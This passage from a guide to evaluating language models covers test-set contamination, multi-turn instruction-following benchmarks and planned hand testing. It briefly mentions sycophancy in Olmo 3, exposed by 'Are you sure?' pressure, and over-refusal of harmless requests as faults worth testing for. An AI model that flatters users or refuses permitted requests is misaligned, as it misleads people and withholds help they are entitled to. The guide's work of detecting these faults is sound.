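If four of HumanEval's 164 problems leak into the training data and the model would have solved half of them anyway, memorizing all four adds 1.2 points. That is well within the noise, and may be why decontaminating the Tülu 3 mixture made so little difference to Apertus.

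A large leak of test questions into the training data can make a benchmark score meaningless. In late 2023, the group behind Chatbot Arena trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on reworded MMLU test questions. Its MMLU score rose from 54.8 to 85.9, about the level of GPT-4, and n-gram matching would have missed the reworded questions. Accidental contamination inflates scores less. In 2024, Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K and found that some models scored up to 8 points lower on them than on the original benchmark, while the leading models' scores hardly dropped.

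In an ablation, test questions that leaked into the base model's data affect both arms, so their effect mostly cancels out, but a leak in only one of the datasets being compared does not cancel out. Fine-tuning may also bring out answers that the base model had already memorized. In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen models' mathematics scores. Lambert thinks only contamination can explain this, while the researchers pointed to Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Under either explanation, the model learned no mathematics from the reward, and a developer who tested a new dataset only on Qwen could mistake such a gain for the effect of the data. Repeating the experiment on a second model family helps, as does using questions written after the base model's release. Hugging Face also runs GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, to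 check whether a model can still solve the problems after they are changed.

### Conversations with several turns

Most of these tests stop after one response. MT-Bench has a second turn, and IFBench has a version in which the model responds to a request and then rewrites the response to satisfy a constraint. Multi-IF, which Meta researchers published in 2024, extends IFEval to three turns, with new instructions at each turn. OpenAI's o1-preview followed 87.7% of the instructions in the first turn and 70.7% in the third. Hugging Face used prompts from Multi-IF to test SmolLM3's mode switching.

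A multi-turn test can also send fixed messages that put pressure on the model, such as the "Are you sure?" that exposed sycophancy in Olmo 3. Fixed messages make the test easy to repeat, but they don't respond to what the model has just written, as real users do.

### Testing by hand

Hugging Face advises developers to talk to every model they train, even when its scores look fine. Its team noticed by doing this that SmolLM3 ignored system messages, a fault that had not shown up in the benchmark results.

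Testing a model by chatting with it works better with a plan. The developer can write 20 or 30 openings that cover ordinary use, such as a greeting, a role set in the system message, a change of subject, a correction from the user, a question with no answer, and a harmless request that sounds dangerous (over-refusal tests cover this last case more fully), and use them with every new checkpoint. The person comparing two models should read the conversations in random order, without the models' names.

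Small samples reliably reveal only common faults. If a fault occurs in 10% of conversations, 20 conversations have an 88% chance of including at least one case. If it occurs in 1%, the chance is 18%, and it takes about 300 conversations to reach 95%. Small samples also need a clear majority to show that one model is preferred. In 20 blind comparisons, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and a split of 13 to 7 or wider about a quarter of the time.

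Marin has automated part of this work with LM-Marina, a version of Chatbot Arena run by AI agents, to look for weaknesses that its benchmarks miss. Agents can hold far more conversations than a development team can, but if they also pick the winners, the length and style of responses may bias them, as with other judges. A developer can use the agents to find suspicious conversations, then read those in full.
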